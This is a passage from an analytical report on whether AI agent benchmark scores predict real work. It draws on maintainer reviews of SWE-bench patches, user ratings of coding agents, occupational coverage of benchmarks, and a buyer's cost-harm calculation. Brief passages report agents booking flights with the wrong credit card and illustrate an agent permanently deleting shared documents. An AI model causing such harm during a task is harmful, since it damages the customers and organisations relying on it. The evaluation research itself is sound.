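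Both accounts may be partly true. A model can do well on tasks that software can grade and less well on front-end design, where a person has to judge the result. That pattern can appear even if its developers didn't train for the tests. The critics were anonymous and gave no measurements, while Google had an obvious interest in denying the story.

Results for a later version, Gemini 4 Carbon, are consistent with a strong but uneven model. Tom's Hardware reports that it led version 5 of the Intelligence Index by one point and came first on four of its nine tests, but at programming it trailed Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. These are also benchmark scores, though, and the employees complained that benchmark scores didn't match their experience. Records of what happened when programmers used Gemini 4 on their own projects would be much better evidence, but neither side offered any in Bloomberg's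 account.

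## Do benchmark scores predict results in real work?

A few researchers have compared models' benchmark scores with how well the models did when people used them for their jobs, almost always for programming. A score can overestimate how much work a system will get done, and it can rank systems in the wrong order. A buyer choosing between two agents can tolerate an overestimate if it affects both equally, but not a wrong ranking.

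### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures the first fault on SWE-bench Verified. METR hired four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, including 265 that had passed the tests. They worked on GitHub, in private copies of the old code, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

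The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers differ in taste, and METR didn't want to blame the models for that, so it divided each model's result by the human one:

adjusted acceptance = share of tasks with an accepted change / 0.68

A model with 34% of its changes accepted gets 50%. A change that failed the tests counts as rejected.

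On average, maintainer acceptance was 34.9 percentage points below the benchmark score, or 24.2 points below after the adjustment. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore rejected roughly 60% of the changes that had passed, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. METR rounds this to "roughly half".

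The 24-point gap is imprecise. With only 47 human fixes, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some human fixes, since these were already in their projects, which would have raised the human rate and exaggerated the gap. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which they wouldn't normally do. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest, where one person did all the reviewing.

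Some rejected changes worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem, despite passing the tests. METR also tried a softer standard that counted any change a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Scores were still about half the scores based on the tests.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would read the reviewer's comments and try again, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review. A rejected change may need only a few minutes of tidying. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents perform alone than of how they perform under supervision.

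### A different order

METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, once by the tests and once by the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | By the tests | By the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
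| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when the models are scored by the tests, but ties for last with a much older model when they are scored by the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the tasks don't vary enough in length, and that a difference between two minutes and four means little. But GPT-5's lower rank is consistent with the reviews, in which its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. A company that ranked these models by test results could have chosen GPT-5 over Opus 4 and spent more time cleaning up its code.

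The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and scores on Verified have since reached 95%. FrontierCode, the newer test of code quality, provides a partial update because its pass criteria come from maintainers. According to *Schreibt KI wirklich guten Code?*, a German trade report, more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects spent over 40 hours on each task. The best model at launch scored 13.4% on the hardest set and 34.3% and 51.8% on the two easier ones. Cognition, which built the benchmark, sells a coding agent and wanted tasks that would be hard for current models, so these scores can't replace METR's. But they suggest newer models still had trouble writing code a maintainer would accept.

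### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5. Programmers who had been using it in Claude Code went back to older models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, until 1 July. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro and Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2%, so programmers who switched to Opus 4.8 were using a model that scored 10.8 percentage points lower, and they had not chosen when to switch.

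In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used a natural experiment to estimate the effect of access to Fable 5, comparing 297 affected developers with 8,908 others on GitHub. The estimated effect on the share of pull requests merged within seven days was an increase of 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied five model upgrades during 2026, with benchmark gains of 5 to 18 points. The merge rate fell by 0.9 points and weekly merged work rose by 2.4%, but either change could be due to chance. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper, gives the main results.

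Whether a pull request was merged is a weak measure, though. About 95% of the time, the person who opened the pull request also merged it, usually with no approval from anyone else, so a merge mostly means that the developer was satisfied. METR's maintainers might have sent much of the same code back. Even when someone else decides, the author's history and connections with a project can improve the chance of acceptance more than including tests does, according to a study of 659,501 pull requests cited in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026). The paper also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, in which a merge was a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

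Hua suggests another explanation, that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do. A stronger model would then have little room to help, at least within 19 days. The interval also includes a gain of four points, which a large company might well pay for. The study is evidence against the assumption that ten more points on a benchmark will raise a team's output without any change in the work it gives to agents.

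### Stars for a coding agent

Merge records don't show what it was like to work with the agent. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from people who used the web version of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own projects. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions and 15,000 users. Each time the agent stopped, the user could give it one to five stars. The researchers assigned each new conversation to one of two models at random, so neither model got easier work on average.

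Users rated only about 5% of sessions. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict ratings for the rest from clues such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the user saved the code to a shared project. They then used the real ratings to correct the predictions for bias, which reduced the uncertainty by about 40%. Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 5.9% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-5 about 7.8% lower than Sonnet 4.

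Chen and colleagues then sorted the sessions into seven kinds of work and matched each kind to a benchmark. For the switch from Sonnet 4 to GPT-5, the changes were:

| Kind of work | Users' ratings | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing failed automatic builds and checks | +24.1 | +28.9 |
| Fixing issues in a codebase (SWE-bench) | +7.5 | +1.8 |
| Testing code | +4.0 | +21.8 |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6 | −0.8 |
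| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1 | +15.8 |
| Research (GAIA) | −7.8 | +14.6 |
| Writing a program from scratch | −17.9 | +19.0 |

GPT-5 beat Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Sonnet 4 for four of the seven kinds of work.

The researchers calculated a correlation for each comparison, which is high if ratings rose most where benchmark scores rose most. It was 0.66 for the switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 and −0.11 for the switch to GPT-5. They suggest that working with people creates difficulties that the benchmarks don't include. Users sent GPT-5 32% fewer messages and saved code to their projects 16% less often, so they may have been giving up sooner. The bottom three rows of the table fit this explanation, because vague issues, research and new programs usually take some discussion, whereas it is easy to check whether a failed build has been fixed.

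The explanation is plausible, but seven pairs of numbers are weak evidence for it. The second correlation is −0.11 in the paper's text, −0.18 in its table, and about +0.30 when recalculated from the seven published rows. Without the row on failed builds, the recalculated figure drops to −0.35. Even if the published values are right, the 95% intervals run from about −0.2 to 0.9 for the first correlation and −0.8 to 0.7 for the second, so there may be no real difference between them. A simpler count gives the same result for both switches. The model that scored higher on the benchmark was also the one users favoured in only four of the seven kinds of work, which makes benchmark scores a poor guide to choosing an agent.

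User ratings are also imperfect, because a user may not notice that a pleasant agent has written bad code. In this study, ratings correlated only weakly (0.12) with objective signs of progress, such as saved code. But users often decide whether to keep paying for an agent, so their opinions matter to a buyer even when users misjudge the code.

### Which jobs the tasks come from

All of these studies concern programming. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined how much real-world work benchmarks cover. They built two classifications from O*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations. One divides work into 23 job families, then occupations, then tasks such as preparing an accountant's adjusting journal entries. The other divides it into 41 skills, such as getting information or working with computers.

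The researchers collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks. GPT-5 classified each sampled task by the job families and skills it involved. Two people checked 90 of these classifications and agreed with about 90% of them. The researchers then compared the number of benchmark tasks in each job family with the number of people who work in it.

Computing and mathematics, mostly programming, has by far the most benchmark tasks but only 7.6% of US employment. Several other families also do most of their work on computers and have almost no tasks:

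| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each skill by its importance to each job. They barely test dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job. Wang and colleagues think this is because benchmark builders prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check.

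The imbalance can change a battery's score considerably. Suppose an agent solves 80% of software tasks and 40% of everything else. On a battery where software makes up 38% of the tasks, as in Harbor-Index, the agent would score about 55%. If software were weighted by computing's share of employment, it would score 43%. Reweighting can't help with a kind of work that has no tasks, and law has almost none.

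Employment isn't the right standard for everyone. A developer whose customers are mostly programmers has good reason to test mostly programming, and better programming agents could speed up other work by writing software for it. The mismatch with employment matters most when a company uses a battery's average to support a claim about work in general.

### Relevant without being representative

This method counts a job family as covered if a benchmark has even one task in it. By that measure, SWE-bench covers three of the 23 job families, WebArena covers nine, and all 43 benchmarks together cover 13. WebArena covers more families than many newer benchmarks, even though it reproduces only a few websites.

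Wang and colleagues distinguish relevance from representativeness. A task is relevant to a job if the job includes something like it, and representative only if it has the scope, context and difficulty of the real work. For example, one WebArena Verified task is to find the number of successful orders in each month from January to May. A sales manager might well need those numbers, but would then have to work out why orders fell in March and persuade somebody to act, and the benchmark tests neither. About 27% of the tasks in the study needed only one skill.

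The same problem exists within programming, where every SWE-bench task can be realistic and the set can still be a poor sample of what programmers ask for. Pipeline Mag reports that JetBrains Research compared SWE-bench Pro with 4,782 real sessions with coding agents. New features and bug fixes make up 94% of the benchmark but only about 45% of the sessions. The other sessions were questions, planning, code review and reorganising code that already worked. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues that SWE-bench rankings may misrepresent how models compare on other software tasks like these.

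### Predictive validity on an industrial benchmark

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that leaderboards should rank systems by *predictive validity*, which it defines as the correlation between a system's rank on the benchmark and its rank on tasks outside it. The paper bases its argument on AssetOpsBench, where agents help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers and pumps by reading sensor data, diagnosing faults and writing work orders.

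They ran no new experiments. They combined the findings of 14 teams that had extended AssetOpsBench with those of seven earlier papers, and proposed three tests of whether a ranking carries over:

- Hold back some tasks at random and see whether the ranking on the rest predicts the ranking on these.
- Rank the systems on every kind of equipment except one, then test them on that one.
- Reword the requests without changing what they ask for.

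They also stated in advance what would prove them wrong. For example, if the two rankings correlate at 0.85 or more on at least two of the three tests, they will accept that the problem is minor.

Patel and colleagues conclude that rankings based on a single average score don't carry over to new settings. Their main evidence comes from a competition described in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026). Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then tested each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios with unfamiliar equipment. In the planning track, the public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 entries. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 entries, and the public leader completed eight of the 11 public scenarios but five of the 11 hidden ones.

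The execution result is weak evidence. For an entry that passes 60% of the time, the standard error on 11 scenarios is about 15 percentage points, and the 13 entries had only five different public scores. A correlation near zero could appear by chance even if the underlying skill carried over perfectly. The correlation's 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, and the position paper describes the result as only suggestive. Choosing each team's best public result also favours lucky runs. Every entry used the same model, Llama-3-70B, so the competition compared prompts and scaffolds, and its results can't show whether rankings of models carry over.

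The 14 extension studies are unpublished reports, and several are student projects. In one of them, success on PHMForge, a set of 99 equipment-diagnosis tasks, fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors, although the tasks had the same format. It fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the requests used the looser wording of a machine operator. The motor tasks may be harder, and neither result shows whether a different system would have come first. Still, a factory that chose an agent for its score on bearings would probably find that it did worse on motors.

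The three proposed tests would show only how well one set of benchmark tasks predicts another. Patel and colleagues admit this and say that they have no data on results in deployed systems, such as how often operators overrule the agent or whether there are fewer breakdowns. The tests are an easy way to catch rankings that are too fragile to use, but a ranking that passes could still fail to predict how well agents work in a factory.

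### What fidelity and coverage can't promise

Benchmark builders have responded to such gaps by including more of what the job involves. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code resolved 38.8% of attempts, compared with 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro. The exact figure means little because Real-SWE has only ten tasks and the firm that made it also published the results. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, which adds the colleagues missing from SWE-bench. It places an agent in a simulated company where requirements are scattered among 26 colleagues and sometimes conflict. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that check for a fix but fully completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments.

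Both newer benchmarks are harder partly by design, and the 8% includes only assignments that were entirely correct. But the scores dropped within software engineering, where benchmarks are most realistic. A depth-first benchmark best predicts results for the parts of a job that it reproduces. SWE-bench leaves out the reviewer, the colleagues and the usual mix of requests, and adding any of these can change the result. There seems to be no study like METR's for web agents, so it is not known how much a WebArena ranking would change on live sites.

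Adding a legal benchmark to a battery widens its coverage, but the average represents legal work only if the tasks resemble what lawyers do and are weighted by how often they do it. AgentBench, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and Harbor-Index use tasks chosen for other reasons, such as availability, cost or difficulty. Their averages may still track general progress quite well, but there is no good reason to read one as the share of a company's work that an agent could do.

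### The data that would settle it

The most useful data would come from organisations that randomly assign incoming jobs to two or more agents. Each agent would need benchmark scores from the same scaffold, recorded beforehand so that nobody could choose the most flattering test later. People responsible for the work would judge the results without knowing which agent produced them, and record how long they spent checking and correcting them. Someone would then need to track the work for several months to see how much of it caused trouble or had to be redone.

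Such a study would need to be large. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between two agents that succeed about 60% of the time takes about 1,500 jobs each. Testing whether a benchmark predicts results in general also takes many agents. With 30 agents and an observed correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 0.3 to 0.8. The study would also have to cover several kinds of work, or it would show only whether one kind of benchmark predicts results in one kind of job.

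According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), the AIDev dataset already collects agents' pull requests from public projects, along with the reviews and comments they received. But people chose which agent to use for each job, so apparent differences between agents may reflect differences between jobs. METR's randomised trial of developers with and without AI avoided that problem, but its results became unreliable because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study (*February 2026 Progress Report*, 2026). Random assignment between two agents, as on OpenHands, should be easier to arrange, since nobody has to work without AI.

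Smaller experiments could test one missing piece of realism at a time. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) does this for τ-bench, where a language model normally plays the customer. It used people instead on 165 tasks and kept the agent and grader the same, so any change in the results comes from the customer. METR's study did something similar for the grader in SWE-bench, and the same approach would work for comparing WebArena's copied sites with live ones.

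## How should an organisation use each kind of benchmark?

Few organisations could test each agent on 1,500 jobs before choosing one, so most have to rely on published scores and a small test of their own. Batteries and depth-first benchmarks help at different stages of that process.

### What a buyer is comparing

The downstream evaluation that Kapoor and colleagues describe in *AI Agents That Matter* compares whole packages of a model, a scaffold, a price and some amount of human checking.

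Some packages cost far more than a simple alternative that works as well. Kapoor and colleagues tested LATS, an elaborate scaffold that explores several possible solutions, on HumanEval's short programming problems. With GPT-4, it solved 88.0% of them for $134.50. They also tested GPT-4 with only a rule to retry, up to five times and with slightly more randomness each time, when its code failed the example tests. This solved 93.2% for $2.45. Both the problems and the model are old, and elaborate scaffolds may do more for harder work, but a plain system is cheap to include in a comparison.

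Prices also go out of date. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, as Kapoor and colleagues note in their HAL paper. If a benchmark publishes how many tokens each system used, a buyer can recalculate the cost at current prices.

### Was the test new to the agent?

A developer can tune an agent to the tasks in a public benchmark, so a high score may not carry over to other work. The usual protection is *held-out* data, which developers can't use while they build the agent. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general a benchmark is meant to be, the more its held-out data should differ from the rest. They checked this for the 17 agent benchmarks they had sorted by generality, and gave credit to builders who only planned to hold data out:

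| What the benchmark is meant to measure | What it should hold out | Benchmarks that did |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed type of problem | More problems of that type | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Problems under new conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Whole kinds of task | 1 of 8 |
| Work across domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

WebArena had no held-out tasks. Its leading agent in mid-2024, STeP, completed 35.8% of the tasks, more than twice as many as the best agent in the original paper. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for kinds of task they knew were in the benchmark. For example, to open a user's profile on the forum, the agent added "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. This works until the site changes its addresses, and it may not work on other forums. The design suited the developers' research, which studied how to combine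 procedures for known tasks, but a company that chose STeP from the leaderboard to work on its own websites could have got much worse results.

For SWE-bench, Kapoor and colleagues suggest holding out projects in languages other than Python. A company whose software is written in Java needs to know how well an agent works in Java, which SWE-bench's score doesn't measure. The company can test agents on its private records of past work, because no developer has tuned an agent to them.

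### What the extra money buys

A buyer can use HAL's cost–accuracy frontiers to rule out systems that cost more without doing better. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of nine benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Princeton University lists Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 68% in the same scaffold, but the Opus run cost $1,351 and the Sonnet run $506. Kapoor and colleagues also found that raising a model's reasoning effort left its accuracy unchanged or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

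The frontiers are less exact than they look. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) rebuilt them from HAL's records for seven benchmarks and tested each step from one system to the next more expensive one. In 27 of 35 steps, the gain in accuracy could have been chance. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the leading run cost $171 and scored 14.6 points higher than a run costing $34, but with 48 tasks, even that gap could have been chance. It may still be real, and a company with valuable repairs to make could reasonably pay for the leader. On USACO, which has 307 tasks, the gains in all four steps were distinguishable from chance.

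Published costs can be wrong too. One run was listed at $489, but Srinivasan and Menzies calculate about $42 after applying the discount for text the model had already processed.

### Failures that cost more than others

Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card number. They found agents in HAL's records that had used the wrong credit card to book a flight.

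*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a made-up example of two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. When they fail, one puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents. A pass rate doesn't show this difference, which would matter to any office.

A separate safety score can hide the same difference. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the model 0.96 out of 1 for safety on airline customer service. The score is 1 minus the product of how often the agent broke a rule and how serious the breaches were on average. GPT-5.5 broke a rule about 6.4% of the time, with an average severity of 0.6, where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. An airline with 10,000 requests a week would see about 640 breaches if its requests resembled the test. The estimate is rough,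 because a language model judged the breaches and the test has only 26 tasks.

### The same task five times

A pass rate also leaves out agent consistency. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in GAIA and in a corrected subset of τ-bench. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then

consistency = (2p − 1)²

and a system's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

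Suppose two agents each have a pass rate of 80%. One passes the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time, which gives a consistency of 1. The other has an 80% chance of passing each task, which gives a consistency of 0.36. A company can find out which kinds of job the first agent fails and send those to people, but it can't tell in advance which jobs the second will fail. If failures are easy to detect, as with code that comes with tests, the company can run the second agent again. Two attempts would both fail only 4% of the time, while rerunning the first agent would gain nothing.

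Consistency means little without accuracy, because an agent that fails a task every time also counts as consistent. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents, at 16.7%, has a higher outcome consistency than ten of the others. Measuring consistency from five attempts per task also overstates it for unpredictable agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five attempts it would average 0.2. Figures from the first version of the paper aren't comparable with later ones, because a mistake in the formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero.

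Outcome consistency can still distinguish systems with similar accuracy. On the τ-bench subset, Princeton University reports 82.1% accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, with outcome consistency of 0.79 and 0.86 respectively. The difference in consistency could be chance, since the subset has only 26 tasks, but it gives a buyer a reason to repeat each task when testing the two.

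Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and some models did noticeably worse. This sensitivity matters more to a company whose thousands of customers phrase their requests differently than to one that sends the agent the same form every time.

### A worked choice

The figures in this example are invented. A company wants an agent to handle customer requests and has two candidates:

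| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80% | 74% |
| Cost per task | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Tasks with a harmful failure | 2% | 0.2% |

Each completed task is worth $10 to the company. Each harmful failure, such as a refund to the wrong person, costs it $200. Other failures cost nothing beyond the price of the attempt. Then

value per task = completion rate × $10 − cost − harm rate × $200

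For system A, this is $8.00 − $2.00 − $4.00 = $2.00. For system B, it is $7.40 − $0.50 − $0.40 = $6.50. A leaderboard would rank A first, but B is worth more than three times as much to this company.

A's six extra points of accuracy are worth only 60 cents per task. That is less than the difference in price, so B would be the better choice even if harmful failures cost nothing. A is better only for buyers whose completed tasks are worth more than $85 each, as legal or engineering jobs could easily be.

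The result also depends on what ordinary failures cost. If someone has to spend time fixing each one, B's advantage shrinks because A has fewer of them. A would overtake B at about $58 per failure, but above about $25 both systems lose money and the company would do best to use neither. HAL's plots include the option of using no system by starting each frontier at zero cost and zero accuracy.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) generalises this calculation by adding the dollar cost of each request to prices for each second of delay, each error and each failure to answer. An organisation sets the price of an error by asking how much money would exactly compensate it for that error. Harmful failures need their own price, because a single price would treat a misplaced file like a deleted one.

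The cost of an agent also includes the people who check its work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. The study then looked for the cheapest rule for passing cases to a human reviewer that would bring each system up to a 76% target, and tested the rule on cases that hadn't been used to choose it. GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. Over 10,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews than Sonnet 5, although their scores were almost the same. Few hospitals would accept 76%, though, and the comparison might be different at a higher target.

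### From a battery to the organisation's own tasks

Before looking at any scores, an organisation should write down what a success, an ordinary failure and a harmful failure are worth to it. Otherwise, people can easily choose values that favour a system they already like. The organisation can then test in three stages, each closer to the job and more expensive per system than the last.

A battery is a good way to make a shortlist. Its results are free to the buyer, cover many models, and separate strong models from weak ones fairly well. But they don't separate close competitors, and predictions from Harbor's scores were typically off by about six points, so keeping every system within roughly ten points of the leader is safer than keeping only the top three. The shortlist should also include at least one cheap system, because a low price can outweigh a few points of accuracy, as the worked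 example shows.

The buyer can then use the depth-first benchmark whose tasks are closest to the job to cut the list to two or three systems. It should check that the score comes from a scaffold it could use, that the benchmark held out suitable data and that someone has audited the graders. If no benchmark is close to the job, skipping this stage is better than trusting a poor match. The earlier battery results help here because they can show that a system leading one benchmark trails on most others. Such a system might be a real specialist, or its developers might have tuned it to the benchmark, as STeP's did, and only a test on new tasks can show which.

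The last stage uses the organisation's own tasks in the scaffold it plans to deploy, because changing the scaffold can reorder close competitors. These tasks can come from past work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes five teams that built their own benchmarks, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. The requests should be left as they were written, because according to *AlphaEval* (2026), real tasks come with unwritten constraints, and a test with perfectly clear instructions would leave out that difficulty.

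The test should include the organisation's current way of doing the work. Otherwise, it can show which agent is better but not whether the organisation should use one. Only 39% of the teams surveyed for *Measuring Agents in Production* compared their agents with existing software or people.

A company with many candidate systems can save money by testing in rounds. It gives each system a few tasks, drops the lower-scoring half and spends the rest of the budget on those that remain. Srinivasan and Menzies replayed this method, called successive halving, on HAL's SWE-bench results. About 80% of the time, it picked an affordable system whose results couldn't be distinguished from the best one's, for 6.6% of the cost of running everything. Matching the best system this loosely is a lenient target, the benchmark is small, and the method saved less when the cost of each task wasn't known in advance.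 Their version drops systems by accuracy, which could eliminate system B from the worked example. Ranking by value per task would avoid this.

### What 50 tasks can and can't show

If a system passes 80% of n randomly chosen tasks, the 95% interval for its true pass rate is approximately

±1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

If an agent scores 80% on 50 tasks, the margin of error is about ±11 points, so its true rate could be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks.

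Running both systems on the same tasks makes the comparison sharper, because neither can get an easier set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing the two question by question. Suppose A passes 40 of 50 tasks and B passes 37:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 35 | 5 |
| A fails | 2 | 8 |

The 43 tasks on which the systems agree don't help determine which is better. A leads by six points, with an interval of about ±10 points because both systems ran the same 50 tasks. If each had run a different set of 50, the interval would be about ±16 points. Detecting a true six-point lead with this pattern of agreement would take about 300 shared tasks, or about 770 per system if the tasks were different.

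If one system passes every task that another passes, it must also pass at least six more for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. On 48 tasks, six is 12.5 percentage points, so Srinivasan and Menzies calculate that SWE-bench Verified Mini can't distinguish a smaller gap from chance.

Repeating each task and averaging the results also reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts. Together with pairing, it can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). It doesn't replace a wider choice of tasks, because 50 tasks run five times still represent only 50 kinds of request.

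A company may not need to know which system is more accurate. In the worked example, A would have to be 15 points more accurate to break even on its extra $1.50 per task. Its estimated lead on the shared test above is between −4 and 16 points, which almost rules that out. Fifty tasks are usually also enough to estimate the price well.

Harm is much harder to measure. An ordinary test of 50 tasks can barely estimate the harm rate, which is the largest part of the difference between A and B. A system that does harm in 2% of tasks has a 36% chance of getting through 50 tasks without doing any. If a company sees no harm in 50 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. At $200 per harmful failure, that would cost $12 per task, more than a success is worth. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 tasks with no harmful failures.

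Testing risky situations on purpose is more efficient. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of requests involve a customer asking for a refund they shouldn't get, and A wrongly pays 40% of them. Its harm rate from these requests is 5% × 40% = 2%. Testing A on 50 such requests would measure the 40% to within about 14 points, and so the harm rate to within about 0.7 points. To calculate the harm rate, the company has to know how often the situation arises, which its records may show. These tests will also miss any danger the company didn't think of. The company should keep these tasks out of the average pass rate, because they are far more common in the test than in the job.

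### When the sequence should change

An organisation that wants a general assistant for its staff can't list the assistant's jobs in advance, so it should give more weight to breadth. It might sample 200 requests, 20 from each of ten departments. At a pass rate of 80%, this would measure the overall rate to within about 5.5 points, but each department's rate only to within about 18. Published benchmarks for separate kinds of work can provide some of the missing detail, provided the organisation looks at the individual scores as well as the average.

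A general assistant can also be less consistent if someone reads its work before using it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this is why coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable. Scores from agents that work alone may understate how useful an assistant is. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's score from 0% to over 86% on a set of hard programming problems.

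For a single high-stakes use, such as the clinical audits, depth matters most. A battery can still screen out models that are clearly too weak, but most of the budget should go to realistic cases from the job, including rare and dangerous ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves a trial. In the worked example, by contrast, enough cheap successes can make up for any amount of harm. If some failures are unacceptable whatever the benefits, the company should first remove systems that exceed the limit on those failures, then calculate value per task for the rest.

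A small buyer may not be able to justify the cost of its own test. AgentBench's operating-system problems took two hours each, and at that rate 50 tasks would take 100 hours. If the buyer has 500 jobs a year, choosing B over A in the worked example is worth $2,250 a year, probably less than the test would cost. With 100,000 jobs a year, the same choice is worth $450,000 a year, which easily justifies a test of several hundred tasks.

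A small buyer can rely more on published results, preferably for a product it can buy as it stands. *AlphaEval*, for example, tested 14 combinations of six models and four commercial products, including Claude Code and Cursor. If the buyer runs part of a public benchmark, it may do best with tasks of medium difficulty. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), these preserved the ranking of agents better than other selections, with an average rank correlation of 0.94, because the hardest tasks added mostly noise. They are less suitable for setting a budget, since Srinivasan and Menzies found that on SWE-bench they understated the cost of the full benchmark by 20.4%.

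It is still worth running an agent on twenty of the buyer's own jobs and checking the results by hand. This can't rank two good systems, but it can show that an agent is unable to open the company's files or keeps ignoring an instruction. The buyer can then start with work that is easy to undo and have someone approve anything that isn't. Many larger teams also learn mainly from use. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 75% of the case-study teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. This is reasonable when mistakes cost little, but a company whose agent makes $200 mistakes has to pay for every one it learns from.

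Whatever the organisation chooses, it will have to test again when the model, scaffold or price changes. Providers sometimes replace a model without changing its name, as Kapoor and colleagues found while running HAL. Repeat tests can be smaller once past results are available. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied 574 past test runs of a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. By choosing each question based on earlier answers, they could estimate the full score from 200 questions, 38.5% of a full run, with an average error of about one point. They deployed a fixed set of questions spread across difficulty levels instead, because it was easier to operate.
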